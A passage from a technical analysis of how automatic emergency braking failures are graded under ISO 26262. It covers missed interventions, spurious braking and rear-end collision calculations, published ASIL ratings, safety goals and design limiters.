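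Drivers can also be wrong about when AEB is working. Automotive Fleet's *Will We Become too Reliant on Driver-Assisting Tech?* (2018) reports a survey by the AAA Foundation, an American road safety research body. A third of owners of cars with AEB did not know that dirt, ice or snow could block its sensors. Such an owner might drive in snow believing the car would brake in an emergency.

Together, these findings suggest that some drivers rely on AEB, but they are weak evidence of how much danger that adds. One reason to expect a modest effect is that AEB may not brake for months at a time, so drivers get little practice in leaving the braking to it, whereas adaptive cruise control gives them that practice on every journey.

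### When the car normally does the braking

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, measured how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control fails. In a Swedish driving simulator, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h on two drives, and the van braked six times on each. On the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which never brakes, so they had to respond each time the van slowed down. On the second they used adaptive cruise control, set to stay 2.5 seconds behind the van. It failed without warning the third and sixth times the van braked, when the van slowed at between 3 and 4 m/s². At 3.5 m/s², a driver who did nothing would have hit the van after about 6 seconds.

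Drivers braked significantly later when adaptive cruise control failed than when they used ordinary cruise control. The effect was very large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drivers reacted faster to the second failure than to the first, presumably because they had learned that the system could fail.

The delay could be longer in real driving. The drivers had all practised with ordinary cruise control, and the van always braked where the road narrowed to one lane, so they had reason to be ready. They had also used adaptive cruise control only briefly before it failed. However, a barrier kept them from steering around the van, as some drivers might on a real road.

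Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues also tested explanations for the delay. In their model, a driver builds up evidence *A* for braking and brakes when it reaches 1. Leaving out random noise, the evidence grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kε* − *m*

Here *ε* is the difference between how fast the vehicle ahead is looming and how fast the driver expected it to loom, *k* is how strongly the driver responds to that difference, and *m* covers all other evidence for or against braking. Looming is the inverse of the time to collision. With ordinary cruise control, the driver expects no looming, so all of it counts as evidence for braking. With adaptive cruise control, the driver expects the vehicle ahead to loom somewhat before the car slows down, so *ε* is smaller and *A* takes longer to reach 1.

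With *k* fitted at 4.8 for ordinary cruise control, this model predicted the average reaction to the failures without further adjustment. A rival model, which assumed that drivers had become less alert, matched the spread of reaction times better but needed *k* lowered to 1.6. Both explanations could be partly right.

A working AEB does nothing until a collision is imminent. A driver who understood it perfectly would therefore expect the same looming as in a car without AEB until the last second or two, and would have no reason to brake later. If AEB alone makes drivers brake later, it is more likely to do so by making them less attentive or encouraging them to follow more closely.

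The baseline argument is much weaker when a car combines AEB with systems that handle normal driving, as cars increasingly do. In supervised automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week field trial of one such system, Pilot Assist. In the second half of the trial, participants were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this behaviour with Pilot Assist became more common over the four weeks.

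Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, cite simulator studies in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. Suppose a driver at 72 km/h is 60 metres from a stopped queue and normally reacts in 1 second. The driver then has 40 metres left and can stop in time by braking at 5 m/s². If the reaction takes 0.8 seconds longer, the car hits the queue at 14 km/h even with braking at 8 m/s². If it takes 1.5 seconds longer, the car hits at 56 km/h with the same braking. If cruise control and AEB have both failed, this driver is worse off than in a car without either.

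Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and adaptive cruise control can fail together if they use the same radar. An assessor who grades AEB alone may assume that the cruise control was still doing the normal braking, when the same fault had stopped it.

### How the automation level changes the grade

A study for the US Department of Transportation shows how much this can affect an ASIL. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) assessed a system that keeps a car in its lane, grading each malfunction separately for the standard levels of automation. At Level 1, the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both under the driver's supervision. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the car does not need a driver to take over.

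They divided Level 2 into two versions because reports of misuse had persuaded them that drivers would not always be ready to take over. The design ensures that the driver stays engaged in one version but not in the other, where the driver may be looking elsewhere.

| Malfunction | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | B | D | D |
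| Too little steering | B | B | D | D |
| Too much steering | D | D | D | D |

Too much steering corresponds to spurious braking, while too little steering or loss of the system corresponds to a missed intervention. If the driver is engaged, losing the function is graded lower than a harmful action, as usual, in this case by two grades. Both get the same grade once the driver stops paying attention.

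The D grade does not apply directly to AEB, because losing AEB matters only in a rare emergency, whereas a lane-centering system steers all the time and the car may leave its lane soon after the system fails. The grade applies more closely to a fault that disables both AEB and the braking in supervised automation. The split at Level 2 also lets manufacturers justify a lower grade by designing the car to keep the driver engaged and providing evidence that it does.

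### Separating silent loss from announced loss

Becker and colleagues graded an unexpected loss of lane centering, in which the function stops without prior warning. For power steering, Brewer and colleagues give ASIL B to an uncontrolled loss of assistance that the driver does not know about, but treat deliberately switching the assistance off as a possible safe state. AEB also needs separate entries for unexpected loss and deliberate switch-off.

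A QM rating is reasonable when a warning lamp signals the loss of automatic braking, provided that the driver notices and understands the lamp. Drivers in the Swedish experiment reacted faster to the second cruise control failure because they knew that the system could fail and were better prepared, which supports this rating.

Silent loss deserves a higher grade than announced loss if drivers rely on the system, and it can also last much longer. Even in the Swedish experiment, where the failures affected normal driving, 9 of the 49 participants said they had not noticed any. A driver is far less likely to notice that AEB has failed. Suppose a driver needs AEB once in ten years. If a silent fault lasts for a year, the chance of needing AEB during that year is about 10 percent. If the car announces the fault and a garage repairs it within a week, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

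Each entry should also state what kind of driver the assessor assumed, because the grade means little without this. It should specify whether the driver is watching the road, how quickly they brake, how closely they follow and whether cruise control is on, with the evidence for each. For example, the assessor might assume a driver who steers and controls the speed, stays at least one second behind the car ahead and brakes within 1.5 seconds. If the manufacturer later adds supervised automation to that car through a software update, the assumption no longer holds and the assessor has to grade the missed intervention again, even though the AEB has not changed.

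## Grading a spurious intervention

When AEB brakes on a clear road, the braking itself creates the danger. The argument for a low grade therefore fails, because it depends on the danger already being on the road, as it is when AEB misses an intervention.

Spurious braking most endangers the driver behind, who did not choose the system, cannot switch it off and may not know that the car ahead has it.

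The driver of the braking car can do little to counter a spurious intervention in time. Braking at 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²) slows a car by 38 km/h in 1.2 seconds, roughly how long a driver might need to react. The driver would then have to see that nothing justifies the braking and override it, if the system allows that. According to *Automatic Emergency Brake System*, a summary of trials with drivers from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the accelerator pedal does not work during emergency braking, so that the brakes don't have to work against the engine.

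Whether the cars collide therefore depends mostly on how closely the second car follows and how quickly its driver reacts.

### What happens to the car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), one behind the other. The AEB in the first car brakes at 0.9 g until the car has lost 50 km/h, which takes 1.57 seconds, and the car then continues at 30 km/h. The driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². For simplicity, assume that both cars reach full braking instantly, although real brakes need a moment to build up pressure.

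If the first car finishes braking before the second has slowed to the same speed, the gap shrinks in total by

*ut* + (*u*²/2)(1/*b* − 1/*a*)

Here *u* is the speed that the first car loses, *t* is the second driver's reaction time, and *a* and *b* are the decelerations of the first and second cars. With *u* at 13.9 m/s, the gap between the cars shrinks by 16.67 metres because of the reaction time and by another 2.85 metres because the second car brakes less hard, a total of 19.5 metres.

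A gap of 1.0 seconds is 22.2 metres at this speed, so the second car gets no closer than about 2.7 metres to the first. A gap of 0.6 seconds is 13.3 metres, and the second car hits the first with a speed difference of just over 33 km/h.

The result changes a lot with how long AEB brakes:

| Braking by the first car | Speed lost | Gap of 1.0 s | Gap of 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34-second pulse | 11 km/h | 18.5 m left | 9.6 m left |
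| Until it has lost 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 2.7 m left | Impact at 33 km/h |
| To a standstill | 80 km/h | Impact at 46 km/h | Impact at 42 km/h |

A 0.34-second pulse is over before the driver behind has reacted. Even if that driver never brakes, a car 0.6 seconds behind takes more than four seconds to reach the first car, and hits it at a closing speed of 11 km/h. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second hits it at either gap. The impact is slightly gentler at the shorter gap because the first car has slowed less by then.

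The strength of the braking matters as well as its duration. If AEB brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 0.9 g, the second car gets only 6.7 metres closer before its driver is slowing as fast as needed, and it does not collide at either gap.

The starting speed does not appear in the formula. In the earlier motorway example, one car follows 20 metres behind another at 120 km/h. If AEB slows the front car by 50 km/h and then stops braking, the gap shrinks to half a metre. If AEB keeps braking, the cars collide at about 46 km/h.

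Small changes in the following driver's reaction time can also determine whether the cars collide and how fast. When AEB cuts the first car's speed by 50 km/h, a driver following 0.6 seconds behind must react within 0.75 seconds to avoid a crash, and a driver 1.0 seconds behind must react within 1.4 seconds. At the 1.0-second gap, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits the first car at 16 km/h, and one who takes 2 seconds hits it at 39 km/h.

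### From an impact speed to an ASIL

An impact at 33 km/h is S2 on two published scales. Sini and Violante, in the simulator study of missed braking, gave S2 to speed differences from 26 up to 36 km/h. In the Turin thesis, Allegra gave S2 to crashes between 25 and 45 km/h.

S1 is defensible. When two cars of equal weight collide and stay together, each car's speed changes by half the difference between their speeds, which is about 17 km/h here. The occupants have seat belts, and the driver behind probably has an airbag. S1 is harder to justify if the vehicle behind is a heavy truck, because the lighter car then undergoes nearly all of the change in speed. A motorcyclist behind has neither a seat belt nor a car body, which could justify S3.

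Exposure depends on how often a vehicle follows closely enough to be at risk. E4 is reasonable if that happens for more than about 10 percent of driving time, which seems likely for gaps of about a second on busy roads but is less certain for gaps of 0.6 seconds. An assessor should therefore rate exposure and controllability for the same situation. Combining the exposure for one-second gaps with the low controllability at 0.6 seconds would overstate the risk.

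The C3 rating is still defensible after this check. At a gap of 1.0 seconds, it is correct if more than one driver in ten takes longer than 1.4 seconds to react, for instance because they glanced at a mirror. At a gap of 0.6 seconds, the rating is hard to dispute.

S2, E4 and C3 add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. The next table changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | Ratings | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
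| AEB takes off 50 km/h with a car close behind | S2, E4, C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Seat belts and airbags keep injuries moderate | S1, E4, C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| At least 90 percent of drivers behind can avoid the crash | S2, E4, C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Close following is less common | S2, E3, C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Moderate injuries, and most drivers can avoid the crash | S1, E4, C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| AEB brakes to a standstill | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
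| AEB brakes for only 0.34 seconds | S0 | none | No ASIL |

Lowering any rating by one step turns ASIL C into ASIL B, and assessors can reasonably disagree about each of those steps. The larger differences in ASIL come from how much speed AEB can take off. An assessor who writes "unintended braking" without giving its strength and duration combines events that range from no ASIL to ASIL D.

Some following cars have AEB, which may react faster than their drivers. Becker and colleagues note in the bus study that ISO 26262 lets assessors count help from other systems towards controllability if those systems are independent of the one under analysis. The AEB in another car is independent, but many cars still lack it, so it cannot justify a better controllability rating for following drivers in general.

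Missed braking got ASIL A or B in the previous section when the analysis treated the driver's inattention as part of the situation. Spurious braking that cuts speed by 50 km/h gets ASIL B or C. Spurious braking still gets the higher grade, as usual, but the difference is about one grade, much less than the gap between QM and ASIL C or D.

### Drivers surprised by false braking

Controllability is a claim about what share of people would cope, so experiments can test it better than the other ratings. In most of the available experiments, the participant is in the braking vehicle.

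*Aktive Gefahrenbremsungen* (German for "active hazard braking"), by Fuchs, Abendroth and Bruder, reports one of the larger studies. They tested 60 car drivers and 30 truck drivers on the Technical University of Darmstadt's airfield. Half a dozen manufacturers and suppliers, including Audi, BMW and Bosch, commissioned the work. The car drivers came from two age groups, 25 to 40 and 50 to 65, and most of the truck drivers drove for a living.

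Each driver followed a special target vehicle at 60 km/h, keeping 20 to 25 metres behind it. The target let the team create a realistic emergency without risking a real crash. The team distracted the drivers by having them read out lines from a set of directions. Over nine laps, each driver experienced two justified interventions, two spurious ones and one emergency in which AEB did not brake.

For justified braking, the cars slowed at 10 m/s² under full braking and 6 m/s² under partial braking, and the trucks at 7 and 4 m/s². The spurious braking also varied in duration. In cars, it was either partial braking that released, full braking that released, or full braking to a standstill.

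The car drivers' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, did not differ significantly between the three kinds of spurious braking, or between spurious braking, justified braking and an emergency without AEB.

The clearest difference was that car drivers shifted their gaze about twice as often during spurious braking as during a critical approach to the target. Truck drivers also did so more often, though the difference was smaller. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that drivers were searching for the reason for the braking and could miss something important ahead while they searched. Most participants found every version disturbing or very disturbing.

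In the muscle measurements, drivers pressed the brake pedal equally hard whether AEB was braking fully or partially for the target. Fuchs and colleagues think the two felt the same at first, so drivers tried to brake as hard as they could. If drivers respond to spurious braking in the same way, they will lengthen or strengthen it when the driver behind needs them to release the pedal. This would also defeat a design that relies on weak braking to protect the car behind.

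In the Munich trials, participants drove past a roadside structure several times without incident, and then someone threw a cube-shaped object into the car's path, which set off the emergency brake. The researchers recorded pedal use, steering and eye movements to find out whether drivers would jerk the steering wheel and how much delay they would tolerate. In other tests, they filmed drivers during false activations.

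Designers were also concerned about drivers leaving a foot on the accelerator. As the car slows, the driver's body moves forward and can push the pedal further down, so the car may accelerate unintentionally when AEB releases the brakes. After a number of trials, designers made drivers move from the accelerator to the brake and back again before the car would drive on. This protects people in front of the car, but after a spurious intervention it also keeps the car slow for longer while traffic approaches from behind. Any system that treats a pressed accelerator as a request to override has the same problem, because the braking itself can make the driver press the pedal.

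The University of the Bundeswehr Munich gives no participant numbers or decelerations for these trials, so an assessor can use the trials to choose a design but cannot derive a controllability class from them.

There is less evidence about drivers who follow a braking vehicle. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020) had 48 people follow a car in a driving simulator at up to 48 km/h. The lead car stopped at eight intersections with stop signs. In one scenario it braked like an automated vehicle, at a constant rate between 1 and 3.25 m/s², and in the other it copied the braking of experienced human drivers.

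Participants' deceleration differed significantly from that of the automated car, but not from that of the car with human braking. This suggests that people match familiar braking better. That would be a disadvantage for AEB, which usually brakes harder and more suddenly than a person. The evidence is only indirect, because participants could see the stop signs and knew the car would stop. The simulator also had no mirrors or engine noise.

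Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work that treated 8 m/s² as a deceleration every vehicle could reach. If the second car in the calculation above brakes at 8 instead of 7 m/s², the impact speed falls from 33 to 30 km/h, though a quicker reaction would reduce it much more.

### What a test track cannot show

The number of participants limits what a trial can show, even if all of them cope. If 90 percent of drivers could cope with an event, the chance that 29 drivers chosen at random would all cope is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. A trial with 29 successes out of 29 therefore supports C2 with 95 percent confidence. C1 requires at least 99 percent of drivers to cope, so supporting it with the same confidence takes 299 successes out of 299.

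Results from sixty car drivers could therefore support C2 but not C1, and only for the task they performed, which in Darmstadt was driving the braking vehicle. Staying in control of that vehicle does not stop the car behind from hitting it.

The same kind of target could test drivers who follow too closely by braking hard in front of them. In Darmstadt, however, participants followed at 20 to 25 metres at 60 km/h, a gap of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, which is longer than the gaps that lead to a crash in the calculation. Drivers who choose to follow by 0.6 seconds may also differ from participants told to do so.

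Keeping participants surprised is also hard, because those who have experienced one emergency expect another, and the Darmstadt drivers had five in nine laps. Real drivers might go for years without spurious braking and then experience it in rain or at night. Fuchs and colleagues warn against applying their measurements directly to systems that brake with a different strength or build up braking differently.

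These limits push the rating in different directions. Participants who expect trouble react faster than drivers in ordinary traffic, but the team in Darmstadt also distracted its participants on purpose, which tends to slow reactions. The safest use of such trials is to show that a particular kind of braking is too hard to control. Showing that it is controllable takes far more drivers, including some in the car behind.

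### Heavy trucks and standing passengers

A heavy truck changes the calculation whether it is leading or following. When the truck has AEB and a car follows it, the car can usually brake at least as hard as the truck. If the truck brakes at 7 m/s², the full rate in the Darmstadt trials, until it has lost 50 km/h, a car 0.6 seconds behind hits it at about 25 km/h instead of 33. At the partial rate of 4 m/s², the car does not hit it. But hitting a truck is usually worse than hitting a car at the same speed, because the truck hardly moves and the car may slide under its rear end.

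The danger is greater when the heavy vehicle is behind. Becker and colleagues quote the American brake standard for buses with air brakes, which gives a stopping distance of 96 feet (29 metres) from 35 mph (56 km/h), an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s². If a bus braking at this rate is 1.0 seconds behind the car in the original example, it hits the car at about 27 km/h, whereas another car would have stopped in time. If the bus is 0.6 seconds behind, it hits the car at about 41 km/h. The car's occupants absorb most of the impact, so an S3 rating is easier to defend.

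On a city bus, spurious braking can injure people even if no vehicle is behind. Standing passengers can lose their balance at 0.13 g, and Becker and colleagues cite an estimate that people need about a second to regain it by shifting their bodies. Keeping the braking brief protects the driver behind but does little for these passengers. If a bus brakes at 7 m/s² for 0.34 seconds, it loses 8.6 km/h, and a passenger who has not braced keeps moving at the old speed until something stops them.

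Bus drivers try to prevent such falls. Staff at transit agencies told Becker and colleagues that drivers regularly check the interior mirror for standing passengers and brake more gently if they see any. AEB without sensors inside the bus cannot adjust its braking in this way.

A bus driver's training can justify a better controllability rating for faults the driver is able to correct. It is a weak justification when the fault is sudden braking, because even an expert driver cannot undo a passenger's fall. Buses carry standing passengers every day (E4) and there is little anyone can do to prevent the harm (C3), so the hazard is rated ASIL B if the injuries are moderate (S1) and ASIL C if they are severe (S2).

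Exposure ratings work best when the failure and the situation are independent, as when a chip fails at a random moment. But a bus drives towards waiting people at almost every stop, a scene that AEB could easily misread, just as passengers are leaving their seats to get off. Spurious braking may therefore be most likely when it can do the most harm, and an average share of time spent with standing passengers would understate the risk.

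### Published grades for unintended braking

Because few manufacturers publish their ratings, Becker and colleagues compared their own with SAE J2980, a guide to ASIL ratings from the engineering association SAE International. The table shows the J2980 range for cars alongside grades from the bus study and the earlier study of ordinary brakes.

| System | Too much or unwanted braking | Too little braking | No braking |
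|---|---|---|---|
| AEB on a city bus | C | B | C |
| Adaptive cruise control on a city bus | C | B | C |
| Traffic jam assist on a city bus | A | QM | B |
| Reverse braking on a city bus | A | QM | A |
| Automated parking on a city bus | QM | A | A |
| Ordinary brakes on a car | D | D | D |
| SAE J2980 range for cars | B to C | QM to D | not listed separately |

The calculated ASIL C for spurious braking by a car is at the top of the SAE range and matches the grade for AEB on a bus. The agreement is weak confirmation because the bus analysts used the same guide to choose and rate their situations.

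The bus study in the first row is an exception to the usual asymmetry, because it gives a total loss of automatic braking the same grade as excessive braking. One likely reason is that buses operate among pedestrians, whom they can easily kill. Another is that the ratings don't compare the outcome with that of an unassisted bus, so a crash that would have happened anyway can still get ASIL C.

Traffic jam assist, reverse braking and parking get low grades mostly because they operate at low speed. At walking pace, a driver behind has time to stop and a collision does less harm. A grade for unintended braking therefore means little without the name of the system and its speed range.

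The ordinary brakes got ASIL D for unintended deceleration, which is above the SAE range. A fault in these brakes can bring a car to a standstill from any speed, and the calculation above gives ASIL D for that. AEB can reach the same grade if nothing limits how long or how hard it brakes. Becker and colleagues add in the brake study that some manufacturers may not count a deceleration as unintended if it is below a threshold, such as 0.2 g. Two companies could therefore give the same hazard different grades because they use different thresholds.

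Severity scales also differ. Allegra put the boundary between S2 and S3 at 45 km/h, while Sini and Violante put it at 36 km/h, so a crash at 42 km/h is S2 on the first scale and S3 on the second. Allegra also tied controllability to severity, pairing S1 with C1, S2 with C2 and S3 with C3. With exposure fixed at E4, the three ratings for any crash above S0 can only add up to 6, 8 or 10. No crash can therefore get ASIL A or C, and an increase of 1 km/h at the 45 km/h boundary moves the grade from B to D.

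This rule has a more basic flaw for spurious braking, because a driver 0.6 seconds behind has very little control whether the crash is mild or severe. Under Allegra's rule, the 33 km/h impact would be S2, E4 and C2, or ASIL B, but the C2 would not depend on what the driver behind could do. Allegra applied the rule only to braking that was too weak. The thesis lists excessive braking as a hazard and mentions the danger to vehicles behind, but leaves it for future work.

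Analysts can disagree even when they use the same scale and scenario, as the two who rated unintended propulsion in the brake study did. They agreed on severity and exposure in every scenario, but for driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, one rated controllability C2 and the other C3. The study published ASIL C with a note that they had not reached consensus. Analysts rating spurious braking can expect similar trouble with controllability, because it is supported by less data than severity and exposure and often decides the grade.

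A manufacturer could make such disagreements easier to resolve by publishing, or at least recording, the gap, reaction time, braking strength and braking duration assumed for each grade. Two teams that disagree over whether to assign C2 or C3 may then find that one assumed a following car 1.5 seconds behind and the other assumed 0.6 seconds.

### When an analysis counts false braking as an annoyance

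Some safety analyses leave out the car behind. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues model an automated car on a straight, one-way, single-lane road with no other traffic. Stationary objects sometimes appear ahead, and the car brakes fully when it estimates that an object is closer than a set distance. A false detection may make the car stop repeatedly, which in their words could make it "functionally useless, but never unsafe".

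Their safety target limits the expected number of collisions per kilometre, which is at most the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability that the car fails to detect one in time. For example, fewer than one object per 100 kilometres and a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 give fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

In this model, a designer can always improve safety by making the system brake more readily, because there is no penalty for false alarms. A car that brakes at every shadow misses fewer objects, and the safest setting would almost never let the car move. On a real road, that setting would regularly cause rear-end crashes, which the model does not count.

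Suppose the car brakes spuriously once every 10,000 kilometres, and one time in ten another vehicle is following too closely to stop in time. Spurious braking then causes one collision per 100,000 kilometres, which uses up the entire target even if the car never misses an object.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not claim that their example is realistic, and they say later that needless braking can injure the occupants and cause a collision with a following vehicle. To account for this harm, they propose estimating how often the circumstances that trigger false braking occur and how likely the car is to brake in them. They would then model the distance to other vehicles, how the drivers of those vehicles brake, and the harm at each impact speed. The calculation for the two cars at 80 km/h is a simplified version of that last step, for one speed and one kind of driver, and a simulation could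 repeat it across realistic traffic.

Drivers in the Darmstadt trials called spurious braking disturbing, and a driver who finds the system annoying may switch it off and lose its protection. But the participants had no one behind them, so their answers describe only how the braking feels in the car that brakes. An analysis that considers only annoyance leaves out the driver behind, who is the person most likely to be hurt.

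## Turning grades into safety goals and design limits

After assessors grade the hazardous events, engineers write safety goals that the design must meet. A goal can cover several hazards, and some hazards may need more than one goal. In the bus study, Becker and colleagues wrote 21 goals for 18 hazards, and eight of the goals apply to AEB. Most goals are broad, such as preventing excessive propulsion in all operating conditions. Engineers then break each goal down into requirements for the sensors, software and brakes. These requirements start with the same ASIL as the goal.

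A safety goal takes the highest ASIL among its hazardous events because one design has to cope with all of them. For example, a corrupted message might cause full braking in an empty car park (QM) or on a motorway (ASIL C). The same software sends the message in both places, so engineers can't build it to a different grade for each. Averaging the grades would also be wrong, because the exposure rating already accounts for how common each situation is.

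Stolte and colleagues analysed a self-driving vehicle that follows a road crew along the hard shoulder to shield the crew from traffic. One of their safety goals covers unintended braking both at walking pace, rated QM, and in a convoy at up to 90 km/h, rated ASIL C. The goal takes the higher of the two ratings.

A broad goal can make a design needlessly expensive, because one severe event raises the grade of everything the goal covers. In the convoy, the team gave ASIL B to unintended braking at 4 m/s², ASIL C to maximum braking with working anti-lock brakes, and ASIL D to maximum braking that locks the wheels. A single goal against "unintended braking" would have put all three at ASIL D. The team wrote separate goals instead, and of these three, only the goal of keeping the anti-lock function working needed ASIL D.

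### Goals for each group of failures

The table gives possible goals for the AEB of an ordinary car, with grades based on the earlier worked examples.

| Group | Safety goal | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost and driver told | None; an ordinary reliability target is enough | QM |
| Function lost silently | AEB must not stay unavailable for longer than a stated time without a warning to the driver | A or B |
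| Action that adds danger | AEB must not brake beyond its limits on strength, speed range and speed reduction | D |
| Action that adds danger | AEB must not brake for longer than a stated time when no collision is imminent | B or C |
| Action that adds danger | AEB must release the brakes when the driver overrides it | Needs its own analysis |
| Damage to ordinary braking | AEB must not weaken or delay the braking that the driver requests with the pedal | D |

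The goal for silent loss allows AEB to fail, as long as the system warns the driver. Meeting it takes much less work, because engineers can build the fault detection and the warning to ASIL B and leave much of the braking function at QM. The goal can't cover an AEB system that works as built but misses a pedestrian, because there is no fault to detect.

The last goal is easier to meet with hydraulic brakes. In the brake study, Becker and colleagues assumed that the force from the driver's foot still reaches the brakes through the hydraulic lines when the electronics add pressure. Fully electromechanical brakes have no such path. Schrade's dissertation on these brakes found that they must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D. Unlike AEB, brakes can't switch off when they fail.

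### The 340-millisecond example

A worked example in ISO/PAS 21448:2019, the forerunner of ISO's SOTIF standard, sets the safety goal of avoiding unintended AEB braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. The example was only informative, and ISO 21448:2022 has since replaced the document, so manufacturers should treat the example's figures as an illustration.

The example also sets these limits on the AEB:

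- It brakes at no more than 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²).
- Its deceleration builds up at no more than 15 m/s³, which means by 15 m/s² each second.
- It operates only between 5 and 80 km/h.
- It reduces the car's speed by at most 50 km/h.

At that rate of build-up, the car is slowing at only 5.1 m/s² after 340 milliseconds and has lost about 3 km/h. If the brakes release as gradually as they build up, it loses about 6 km/h in total. The driver behind has barely begun to react by then but doesn't need to do much.

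Losing the full 50 km/h takes about 1.9 seconds, so justified braking normally lasts far longer than 340 milliseconds. A simple timer that enforced the goal would also cut off the braking that prevents crashes. AEB can't exempt justified braking from the timer, because it brakes only when it judges braking to be justified. To meet the 340-millisecond limit, the perception system has to reject a false obstacle before AEB brakes for it or very soon afterwards.

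The 50 km/h limit is different because the car can enforce it without knowing whether the obstacle is real. It only has to compare its current speed with its speed when braking began.

This also determines which standard applies. If AEB mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes within its limits, ISO treats the event as a SOTIF problem. If a fault lets AEB brake beyond those limits, the event falls under ISO 26262. The limit counts as part of the intended behaviour, so an assessor analysing the road sign error can assume that the limit works.

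ISO does not derive the 340-millisecond figure, although it bases the example on a 2012 conference presentation. A manufacturer whose brakes build up faster should not copy the figure, because the same duration then removes more speed. With the instant full braking assumed in the rear-end calculation, 340 milliseconds of braking reduces speed by 11 km/h.

### How a design limit can lower a grade

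The hard-shoulder vehicle shows how a limit can change an ASIL. Stolte and colleagues first set a safety goal that the vehicle must not cross the line into moving traffic. This goal led to high ASILs for the perception, control logic and actuators, which would have been very hard to meet in an experimental vehicle.

The team then split the hazard in two. If the steering turned as far as it could, the vehicle would swerve across the motorway too fast for other drivers to react. With a limited steering angle, the vehicle would drift out slowly, at 0.4 metres per second in their example. They gave ASIL D to a new goal of limiting the steering angle and lowered the goal of staying behind the line to ASIL B.

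Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, describe the same vehicle and set the steering limit at 3 degrees to the left. Severity stayed at S3 and exposure at E4, but controllability improved from C3 to C1, so the total dropped from 10 to 8, or from ASIL D to ASIL B. They judged that building the steering limit to ASIL D was manageable. The perception software, which is much harder to prove correct, then needed only ASIL B.

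Engineers can do the same with AEB. The rear-end calculation gave ASIL D for spurious braking to a standstill and ASIL C for spurious braking that cuts speed by 50 km/h. If a limiter built to ASIL D ensures that spurious braking never cuts speed by more than 50 km/h, the safety goal for the remaining spurious braking can be rated ASIL C.

However, the steering limit barely restricted the hard-shoulder vehicle, because motorway bends are gentle enough for it to follow all of them within 3 degrees. AEB, by contrast, sometimes needs the maximum available braking.

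### Perception, a second sensor or a limiter

Engineers can try to prevent harm from spurious braking in three places, which have different strengths:

| Place | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better perception | Spurious braking and missed braking | Very hard to prove for complex software |
| A second sensor that must agree | Spurious braking caused by one sensor | More missed braking |
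| A limiter in the brake controller | Braking that is too strong or takes off too much speed | No protection against spurious braking within the limits |

Better perception is the only one of these that reduces both kinds of failure, but a high ASIL does not guarantee it. Developing software to ASIL C helps prevent programming errors, but the software may still mistake a shadow for a car. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements in tests of automated driving. Faults caused 14 percent of them, and performance limits in systems without a fault caused 69 percent. The tests used automated vehicles rather than cars with AEB, but both rely on similar perception.

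A second sensor helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Comparing two identical radars can reveal a broken component, but both will receive the same strong echo from a metal plate. Hanselaar and colleagues make this point about identical channels in general, and add that when two different channels disagree, the comparison alone does not show which is wrong. For AEB, engineers have to decide in advance whether the system should brake when its sensors disagree.

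The limiter is the simplest of the three. It needs the car's speed, the AEB request and a few lines of logic, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It works equally well whether a broken chip or a misread shadow caused the request. It belongs in the brake controller because a fault in the AEB unit could disable a limiter inside that unit. It must restrict only the AEB's requests, not the driver's braking.

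A sensible design uses both of the cheaper measures. The limiter guards against the most severe spurious braking, and requiring different sensors to agree makes the rest less frequent.

### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a demanding requirement with two less demanding ones, a technique called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two new grades must add up to the original. ASIL D can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. ASIL C can become B and A, or C and QM. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, as in ASIL B(D), because they still have to integrate and check the combined design at that level. The split does not relax the target for random hardware failures.

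Each element must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be independent enough that no single failure defeats both.

One safety goal, for example, is that AEB must not reduce speed by more than 50 km/h, rated ASIL D. The AEB unit can meet this goal by ending its braking request in time, and the limiter can meet it by ignoring any request that lasts too long. Engineers could therefore assign ASIL D(D) to the small limiter and QM(D) to the AEB unit, which contains the complicated perception software.

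This split does not work for the 340-millisecond goal, because the limiter can't recognise a false obstacle. A radar and a camera could share that goal, since either can prevent braking by not confirming the obstacle. If the goal is rated ASIL C, the radar might take ASIL B(C) and the camera ASIL A(C). The software that compares their outputs serves both sensors, so it keeps ASIL C.

The AEB unit and the limiter can easily lose their independence by accident, for example if both read the same speed signal. If that signal sticks at 80 km/h, neither detects that the car is slowing, and it brakes to a standstill. The limiter could also use a clock and cut off the braking after 1.9 seconds. But on a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², this would end a justified intervention when the car had slowed by only about 25 km/h. Giving the limiter a separate speed signal is a better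 solution.

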